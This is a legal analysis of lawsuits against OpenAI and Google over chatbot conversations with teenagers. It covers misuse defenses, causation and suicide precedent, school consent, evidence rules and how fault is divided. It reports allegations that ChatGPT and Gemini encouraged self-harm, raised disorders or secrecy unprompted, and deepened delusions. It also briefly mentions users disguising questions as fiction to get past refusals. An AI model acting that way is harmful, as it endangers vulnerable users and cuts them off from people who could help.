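OpenAI also blames Adam's "misuse, unauthorised use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" of ChatGPT, TechSpot reported. The company cites terms of service that forbid users to ask for advice about self-harm, and a clause against relying on the output as their only source of truth.

"Unforeseeable" matters most in that list and is the hardest part to defend. A company that writes a rule against asking about suicide must have expected some users to ask. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of its weekly users, more than a million people, had conversations showing signs of suicidal planning or intent. It published the estimate six months after Adam's death, but users were surely having such conversations before that autumn.

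OpenAI's terms also limit its liability. California's Civil Code does not let a company use a contract to escape responsibility for fraud or wilful injury. In *New England Country Foods v. VanLaw Food Products* (2025), the state Supreme Court held that this rule also bars clauses that only cap the damages for wilful injury. California courts have long refused to let manufacturers disclaim strict liability to consumers hurt by defective products. Whether that second rule helps the Raines again depends on whether ChatGPT is a product.

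The misuse defense looks even weaker against Emma. She typed questions into a search page on a school laptop and read the answers, which is how the page is meant to be used. Google's remark to AFP about attempts to bypass its safeguards may hint at an argument that she got round them. If the chats show that she disguised her questions as fiction or homework after Gemini refused to answer, a jury might assign her some of the blame. If Gemini answered without any such workaround, Google has little basis for alleging misuse.

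### Would the harm have happened anyway?

Courts divide causation into two steps, the first of which is factual. Under California's standard jury instruction, the defendant's conduct or product must have been a "substantial factor" in the harm, meaning more than a remote or trivial one. It doesn't have to be the only cause, but it is not a substantial factor if the same harm would have happened without it.

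To decide causation, a jury would compare what happened with what would have happened if the defendant had behaved properly, when the chatbot might still have been available. For the claim about the missing switch, the jury would have to imagine Emma's winter with AI Mode turned off. For the claim about the missing alert, it would imagine the same conversations up to the day when a reasonable system would have warned someone, so Google would be responsible only for harm after that day.

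Adam's earlier suicidal thoughts make this step harder for his parents to prove, but not impossible. California law holds a defendant responsible for harming someone already vulnerable, but only for the harm it added. The Raines need to prove that Adam probably would not have died when he did if ChatGPT had been safer. OpenAI will reply that a boy with years of risk factors, who said he had asked people for help, might have died anyway.

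### Does the person's own act break the chain?

The second step is legal. A defendant who in fact contributed to a death may still not be liable if the law treats a later act, called a superseding cause, as the real cause. Courts traditionally treated suicide as a superseding cause because they saw it as the person's own free choice.

*Tate v. Canonica* (1960), a California appeals court decision, sets different rules for negligent and intentional wrongs. When negligence leaves someone distressed but still able to understand the act of suicide and control the impulse, the suicide breaks the chain of causation and the defendant is not liable for the death. A negligent defendant can be liable if the negligence causes a mental illness that produces an uncontrollable impulse to commit suicide.

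The rule for intentional wrongs is much easier for families to satisfy. The defendants in *Tate* had allegedly threatened and humiliated a man on purpose. The court held that someone who intentionally causes serious mental distress is liable for a resulting suicide if the distress was a substantial factor in it, even if the victim could have resisted the impulse.

The Ninth Circuit applied the negligence rule strictly in *Corales v. Bennett* (2009). A 14-year-old boy took his own life after a vice principal threatened to punish him for leaving school to join a protest. The court upheld judgment for the school officials because it found no evidence that the boy had acted on an uncontrollable impulse. The precedent is unfavorable for any family suing a chatbot company in California's federal courts, although one harsh meeting is very different from months of private conversation.

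A separate line of cases concerns who has a duty to prevent a suicide. In *Meier v. Ross General Hospital* (1968), the state Supreme Court held that a hospital could be liable for the suicide of a patient it knew was at risk, because preventing it was part of the hospital's job. In *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988), the court refused to impose a similar duty on pastors who had counselled a troubled young man. Google and OpenAI can argue that they resemble a hospital even less than the pastors did. But the parents in *Nally* complained mainly that the pastors had failed to get their son to a doctor, while these families complain that the software itself encouraged the harm.

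*Gavalas* may fit the exception in *Tate* better than *Raine* does. If Jonathan believed what the chatbot allegedly told him about consciousness and death, he may not have understood what he was doing. OpenAI can point to Adam's long planning as a sign that he understood his actions, and his parents will answer that ChatGPT was helping him plan. This assumes that California law applies, which is open to dispute in *Gavalas* because Jonathan lived in Florida.

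Some plaintiffs are trying to avoid the negligence rule. Four of the eight suits in the original request for coordination try to prove carelessness by showing that a statute was violated, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). The lawyers' memorandum cites section 401 of the Penal Code, which makes it a crime to deliberately aid, advise or encourage a suicide. Proving intent is a large obstacle because software has no intentions in the legal sense, so the plaintiffs would need to find a person who acted deliberately.

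Emma's fraud claim alleges an intentional wrong, but it probably would not qualify for the generous rule either. *Tate* requires an intent to cause serious distress, while concealing a danger to win customers requires only an intent to deceive.

### Why Emma's survival changes the argument

Emma is suing over the crisis itself: her distress, her belief that she was gravely ill, the emergency evaluation and the therapy that followed. No fatal act came between Gemini's replies and that injury, so Google cannot use *Tate* to defeat the whole case. If the family can show that AI Mode made her ill, a court could readily hold Google responsible for it.

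The complaint also refers to self-harm, so Google could still use this defense for any physical injury she inflicted on herself, arguing that she understood what she was doing and could have stopped. Such injury would presumably account for a small part of her damages, and a jury might doubt that a 13-year-old in that state had much control.

Other surviving users have sued OpenAI on similar grounds. A Californian with bipolar disorder says that ChatGPT deepened his delusions and encouraged him to attempt suicide, according to Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm*. Paul Hebert, who wrote a book on dependency, alleges months of psychological harm and says OpenAI did not respond to four notifications about suicide he sent in 2025, Tech Observer reported. The Californian will have to separate any harm ChatGPT caused from the effects of his illness. Emma had no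 known illness, so her lawyers can more easily compare her condition before and after she used Gemini.

A lack of earlier problems doesn't prove that AI Mode caused the harm, however, because mental illness often first appears in the early teens, even in children who were doing well. Heavy use of AI Mode could also have been a symptom. A girl who was becoming depressed and had told nobody might well have started typing her worries into it, and her messages would then have increased as she got worse even if the replies did her no harm. The family's timeline doesn't show whether the heavy use caused her illness or resulted from it.

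### What the evidence could show

The order of events inside the conversations would do more to separate these explanations than the dates on which she used the laptop.

| Evidence | What would help Emma | What would help Google |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini's replies | Gemini raised the disorders or the secrecy first, and she repeated its ideas later. | She arrived with these ideas, and Gemini questioned them or urged her to tell a parent. |
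| Times of messages | Her mood fell after long sessions and lifted on days without the laptop. | Her messages were already distressed before her use became heavy. |
| Earlier medical and school records | No sign of illness before December. | Earlier anxiety, or a visit to the school counsellor about it. |
| The psychiatric evaluation of 17 March | She told the doctor about the AI. | She described a different cause and did not mention the AI. |
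| Her other accounts and messages | Nothing comparable elsewhere. | The same subjects on other websites or with friends. |

The evaluation is especially important because a doctor wrote it before any lawyer was involved. Google can argue that later accounts, including Emma's own, reflect a memory shaped by months of therapy and a lawsuit.

A new suit in the San Francisco group uses the first kind of evidence. The family of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon, alleges that ChatGPT introduced dark philosophical themes unprompted after he mentioned a book. His father counted the words "eudaimonia" and "flourishing" 32 times in three sessions, and Mathias later wrote about "the flourishing mind" on the back of a painting, according to KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* (2026). If the logs show that ChatGPT used the phrase first, that is good evidence that it influenced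 his thinking, but not enough to prove that it caused his death.

Expert witnesses would have to establish that conversations with a chatbot can cause this kind of crisis in a teenager, and that they caused Emma's. A higher rate of crises among heavy users may not be enough to prove that the chatbot caused a particular girl's crisis. Suppose that 4 in every 100 girls like Emma would have a crisis over a winter without using a chatbot, and 6 in every 100 heavy users do. Even if the two groups are otherwise identical, only 2 of those 6 crises are extra, so there is a one-in-three chance that the chatbot made the difference for any one of the 6 girls. If 10 in every 100 heavy users had a crisis, 6 of the 10 would be extra, and the chance would be 60%.

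A civil plaintiff must show a probability of more than 50% that the product caused the harm, so statistics alone can prove an individual case only if they show that the product more than doubled the risk. The Ninth Circuit drew that conclusion from California law in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* (1995), a suit over birth defects. Nobody seems to have published such figures for AI Mode. In studies of chatbots in general, it would also be hard to separate the effect of the software from any tendency of unhappy teenagers to use it more.

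Emma's lawyers therefore need a psychiatrist who can work from her records, consider other explanations and say why AI Mode is the most likely cause. In *Messick v. Novartis* (2014), the Ninth Circuit allowed a doctor to use this method to explain a patient's damaged jaw and did not require him to rule out every alternative. But since December 2023, the federal rule on experts has stated explicitly that the side offering an expert must show that the opinion is probably reliable. A judge might exclude the testimony of an expert who relied mainly on the fact that Emma was well in November and ill in January.

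Google's expert would probably argue that a vulnerable girl sought out a listener and would have found another. If she improved after losing access to AI Mode, her family can cite that as evidence that it caused the harm. But her recovery will not settle whether AI Mode was the cause, because she also started therapy at about the same time and her parents had learned that she needed help.

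## Schwarz v. Google and the Texas class action: the school's part

Emma's school supplied the laptop, managed her Google account and used the software that raised the alarm. Google may therefore argue that the school agreed to her use of Search, that warning her parents was the school's job, and that the school should share the blame. Judges have considered school consent mainly in privacy suits. EdTech Law Center, which represents Emma, brought one against Google in 2025.

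### Whether a school can consent for parents

In *Schwarz v. Google*, a proposed class action, parents object that Google collects schoolchildren's data with the school's consent instead of theirs. Law360's *Schwarz et al v. Google LLC* (2025) lists the case before Judge Richard Seeborg in the federal court for northern California. According to heise, the parents rely on federal wiretapping law and the right to privacy in California's constitution, among other grounds, and want damages and an injunction.

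Google asked Seeborg to dismiss the case in July 2025, arguing that the schools' consent was enough and that COPPA, the federal law on children's online privacy, overrides the parents' state-law claims, according to MLex's *Google moves to dismiss edtech privacy suit for collecting K-12 students' data* (2025). The parents replied in August that Google was turning laws meant to strengthen children's privacy against them, and that its "radical" position "finds no support in the law", MLex (2025) reported.

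Seeborg was due to consider the motion in the week of 20 October 2025 (Dinzeo, 2025, *K-12 schools latest battleground in fight over Google's student data collection*). Public coverage does not show whether he has ruled, so neither side can yet cite *Schwarz* as precedent on consent.

Other judges have dealt with parts of the question. In 2020, New Mexico's attorney general accused Google of breaking COPPA by collecting students' data without asking their parents. Google answered that it had followed federal guidance by using schools as the parents' agents, and the court dismissed the suit that year, according to Hunton's *New Mexico AG Suit Against Google Regarding Alleged Violations of COPPA Dismissed*.

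Two more recent rulings favored parents. In November 2024, Judge Rita Lin held that a school's power to consent under COPPA did not bind parents to an arbitration clause that would have kept their dispute with the education company IXL out of court (Bloomberg Law, *Ed Tech Data Harvesting Lawsuit Can Move Forward, Judge Says*, 2024). In a suit against PowerSchool, which sells student-records software, another judge found it plausible that collecting students' data for profit without telling parents was "highly offensive to a reasonable person", Local News Matters reported.

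These rulings are compatible. A school can give the permission that COPPA requires, at least when the company uses the data for education, but that doesn't mean it can consent on parents' behalf to everything else they might object to. COPPA also covers only children under 13, so it would not apply to Emma's chats once she turned 13.

### What the school's consent could mean for Emma

Consent can decide a privacy case, because the alleged wrong is taking data without permission. It matters much less to an injury claim, because parents who sign a form letting their child use a product have not agreed to its defects, just as permission to ride the school bus doesn't cover faulty brakes.

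It is also doubtful that Emma's school agreed to what happened. It had blocked the Gemini app and ChatGPT, so Google would have to argue that the school accepted a third chatbot by leaving Search on.

Google may have a better argument about the parents. Its terms have required schools to get parental consent before students under 18 use additional services, a category that has generally included Search. If Emma's parents signed a consent form, their complaint that nobody asked them would be weaker. But a parent in 2025 would hardly have learned from a form that mentioned only "Google Search" that the service included a chatbot.

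Lin's *IXL* ruling could help Emma if Google cites a limit on liability in its contract with the school. Her lawyers could argue that if a school cannot give up a family's right to go to court, it cannot give up the family's right to damages either. The ruling concerned arbitration and does not bind Emma's judge, but its reasoning applies fairly well here.

### The Texas class action

On 1 December 2026, EdTech Law Center and three other legal organisations filed a much broader case against Google, Alphabet and DeepMind Technologies, Google's AI laboratory, in the federal court in Marshall, Texas. Tech Justice Law's *Class Action Lawsuit Demands Google End Compulsory AI Features in Education Setting* (2026) says the suit accuses Google of knowingly supplying schools with defective products and using its monopoly position to force AI on them. The press release does not list the separate legal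 claims, but the suit combines a product-defect argument with complaints about privacy and market power.

The parents want a declaration of their rights and an order that Google disable the AI features in its education products. The suit is partly a response to the school policy Google announced in November, according to Rogelberg (2026) in *Parents are suing Google, claiming it’s forcing students to use AI*.

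A parent from Berkeley, California, one of the eight who sued, said that teachers have to "play Whack-a-Mole" as Google turns on new AI features on the district's Chromebooks (KQED's *Berkeley Parent Joins Class Action Lawsuit Against Google Classroom AI* (2026)). Emma's family could use similar testimony to argue that her school was not unusually careless, but they would need a witness who could describe the winter of her crisis.

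Google says it gives schools control over the technology in their classrooms. A spokesperson also told Rogelberg that the company works with medical experts to test its models before release, including how they offer crisis support. Emma's lawyers will presumably ask for any tests those experts ran on Gemini 3 Flash.

| | *Emma v. Google* | Texas class action |
|---|---|---|
| Plaintiffs | One girl, through her parents | Parents from eight states, for a proposed class of students and parents |
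| Injury | A psychological crisis over one winter | Harm to learning, privacy and mental health across many schools |
| Remedy | Damages and an injunction | A declaration and an injunction, with no damages |
| Proof | AI Mode probably caused her crisis | Google's conduct affects the class as a whole, and an order is needed to prevent lasting harm |
| How Google can use the schools | To reduce what it pays | To argue that each school can decide for itself |

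The hardest part of Emma's case is showing what the chatbot did to her. The Texas parents don't have to show this for each child, but they must persuade the judge that a single order would suit the whole class, even though some parents and schools like these tools.

They are also better placed to get an injunction. In *City of Los Angeles v. Lyons* (1983), the US Supreme Court refused an injunction to a man police had choked, because he could not show that they were likely to choke him again. Children who still use Google's AI at school can describe a continuing risk. Emma may struggle to do so if her parents now keep her away from it, although that would not affect her claim for damages.

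A loss in the Texas class action should not end Emma's case, even if she belongs to the class. The Ninth Circuit held in *Hiser v. Franklin* (1996) that a class action seeking only an injunction or a declaration generally does not stop class members from suing for damages on their own.

### Google's policy of 3 November 2026

Chris Phillips, Google's vice president for education, set out the new policy on the company's blog in *Designing responsible AI for learning* (Phillips, 2026). The policy covers Gemini, Gemini Notebook, Gemini in Classroom and Google Search. Students in primary and secondary schools will have none of these until an administrator switches them on, according to the passages quoted in *Google To Turn Off Google Search For K-12 Schools* (Schwartz, 2026).

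*Google turns off AI for schoolchildren by default* (2026), the full AFP story on eNCA, lists Search among the products that will be off, as Google's announcement does. Its opening refers to Google switching off its "AI tools", which can give the impression that ordinary Search will stay on.

Google Search will have two modes for schools, neither entirely free of AI, according to Radar Digital's *Google will block Search in schools that refuse AI* (2026). If a school refuses AI, its students will see a message saying that Search is unavailable, Phillips told the New York Times in remarks quoted in McNeal's *Google is making it harder for schools to say no to AI* (2026).

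None of this had taken effect by early December. Google told AFP that the changes would begin in the United States but that it had not set a date, and Rogelberg reports that Google plans to make them early in 2027. In the meantime, Google planned to test a version of Search in some American schools that leads students through homework step by step instead of giving them answers. This may reduce cheating, but it would do little for a child who asks about suicide.

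### What the new policy can and cannot prove

Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence bars using later safety improvements to prove either a defect or the need for a warning. Emma's lawyers therefore can't use the new default to prove that Google should have given a warning.

The lawyers can use the announcement for other purposes, such as contradicting a witness or, if Google disputes it, showing who controlled the product. Suppose a Google manager testified that schools alone decided which features students saw. The lawyers could then show the jury the announcement, because in it Google is changing the default for every school. Google could probably keep the announcement out by admitting that it set the defaults.

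Google says it made the change because schools want control and worry about students taking shortcuts with their work. Rule 407 probably still covers the policy, because the rule applies to measures that would have made the earlier harm less likely and contains nothing about the company's motive.

The rule does not protect Google from evidence of what schools did, because it covers only changes made by a defendant, as the Ninth Circuit held in *Pau v. Yosemite Park and Curry Co.* (1991). Los Angeles schools disabled AI Mode on student devices at the start of the 2026 school year and AI Overviews in November, according to an Associated Press story carried by ABC News. New York City's schools told AFP that they had also disabled AI Mode. If Google tells the jury that nobody can separate Search from its AI, Emma's lawyers can call a Los Angeles administrator to testify that schools there turned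 off both features.

In Texas the policy is part of what the parents are challenging, so Rule 407 matters much less. Google will probably argue that students will soon have AI only where a school has asked for it, and that parents who object should talk to their school board. The parents can answer that a school has little choice if refusing AI means losing the search engine its teachers rely on. That is a good argument that schools are being coerced, but it is less clear that it shows the AI itself is defective.

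### Relying on the school to warn families

In California, a supplier can sometimes rely on the buyer to warn the product's users. To do so, the state Supreme Court said in *Webb v. Special Electric* (2016), the supplier must either warn the buyer adequately or sell to one that it knows is aware, or should be aware, of the specific danger. It must also actually and reasonably rely on the buyer to pass the warning on. The supplier has to prove all this, and the asbestos supplier in *Webb* failed to.

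Google would first have to show that it warned the school about the danger that long conversations pose to a distressed child, or argue that the school already understood that danger because it had blocked two chatbots. But many schools block chatbots to prevent cheating, and even a school worried about mental health could not warn parents about access it didn't know students had.

Google's reliance on schools also has to be reasonable. Education Week (2026) reports that when Google opened Gemini to students of all ages in August 2026, Michael Martin, the new principal of a high school in Plymouth, Ohio, learned of it from a news story. Google says that a blog post in June gave schools time to prepare. The August change came after Emma's crisis and involved a different feature, so it is weak evidence of what her own school knew. But Martin's experience suggests that Google should not assume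 that a blog post reaches the people who deal with parents.

Google does have a practical point, because the school knew how to contact Emma's parents, while Google may have had no address for them. The court in *Webb* took into account how hard it is to warn users directly. If Google had sent the school a clear warning about AI Mode and the school had ignored it, this defense could well succeed.

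### How a jury could divide the damages

Neither the school nor the monitoring company is a defendant, but a California jury can assign them part of the fault if Google proves they were careless and contributed to the harm.

Google can say that the school sent Emma home with a laptop on which AI Mode still worked. The misdirected alert was probably less serious than it looks, because the former counsellor who allegedly received it passed on the warning and Emma survived. It would matter much more if earlier alerts had gone to the same person and nobody had acted on them. Bot Mutiny describes the monitoring company's product as internet-monitoring software. If it was supposed to watch what students typed into web pages, Google will ask why the software flagged a document in March but not months of messages about suicide.

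How much this would save Google depends on the type of loss. Under section 1431.2 of California's Civil Code, which voters approved in 1986, each careless party is liable for all the economic losses, such as medical bills, but only for its own percentage of the non-economic losses, such as suffering.

In a hypothetical example, a jury finds that Emma has $200,000 in economic losses and $800,000 in non-economic losses. It assigns 60% of the fault to Google, 30% to the school, 10% to the monitoring company and none to Emma.

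| Basis of Google's liability (hypothetical) | Economic losses Google owes | Non-economic losses Google owes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence, under California law | $200,000 | $480,000 | $680,000 |
| Fraudulent concealment, under California law | $200,000 | $800,000 | $1 million |
| Negligence, under North Carolina law | $200,000 | $800,000 | $1 million |

In the first row, Emma could recover the missing $320,000 only by suing the school and the monitoring company. If the school is public, North Carolina's governmental immunity may protect it unless it has liability insurance. Immunity would not necessarily stop Google from blaming the school. In *DaFonte v. Up-Right* (1992), a grape-harvesting machine injured a 15-year-old worker, and California's Supreme Court held that the manufacturer did not have to pay the employer's share of the non-economic damages, even though the worker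 could not sue the employer.

The second row gives the family another reason to pursue the fraud claim. In *Burch v. CertainTeed* (2019), a California appeal court held that a company liable for intentional concealment could not reduce the non-economic damages it owed by showing that others were also at fault. The state Supreme Court reached the same result for intentional wrongs generally in *B.B. v. County of Los Angeles* (2020).

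The third row shows one of the few points where North Carolina law would be better for Emma. Courts there can still make one careless defendant pay for the whole injury and leave it to seek contributions from the others. But if the jury put even 1% of the fault on Emma, she could lose the negligence claim entirely.

### Whether the school could have turned off AI Mode

The family will answer that the school can't be blamed for failing to disable AI Mode separately when Google gave it no way to do so. Common Sense Media's *What to know about Google turning on Gemini for schools* supports them, saying that no parent, administrator or student can turn off the Gemini built into Search.

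That seems right about Google's own settings, but Los Angeles and New York still managed to disable AI Mode, probably with web filters.

The family would therefore do better to argue that Google gave schools no ordinary setting for turning off AI Mode than that AI Mode could not be disabled. The first claim is well supported for the winter of Emma's crisis, but Google could disprove the second with one witness from a school that had blocked AI Mode. The Los Angeles evidence helps the family show that a safer design was feasible, but it also helps Google show that Emma's school could have done more.

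I doubt a jury would put most of the blame on the school. Los Angeles and New York, the two largest school districts in the country, disabled AI Mode after a public argument about AI in classrooms that had barely begun when Emma was using it. Her school had tried to keep chatbots away from its students, but Google's design left a gap in the block.

Older California law also limits how far a manufacturer can leave safety to someone else. In *Vandermark v. Ford* (1964), Ford argued that its dealer might have caused a car's brake defect, since Ford left the final inspection and adjustments to dealers. The state Supreme Court held that Ford could not delegate its duty to deliver a car free of dangerous defects. A school is not a car dealer, and the rule helps the family only if AI Mode is a product and was defective. If both are true, Google could still ask the jury to assign the school a share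 of the fault, but it could not avoid all liability by arguing that the school should have found a way to block AI Mode.
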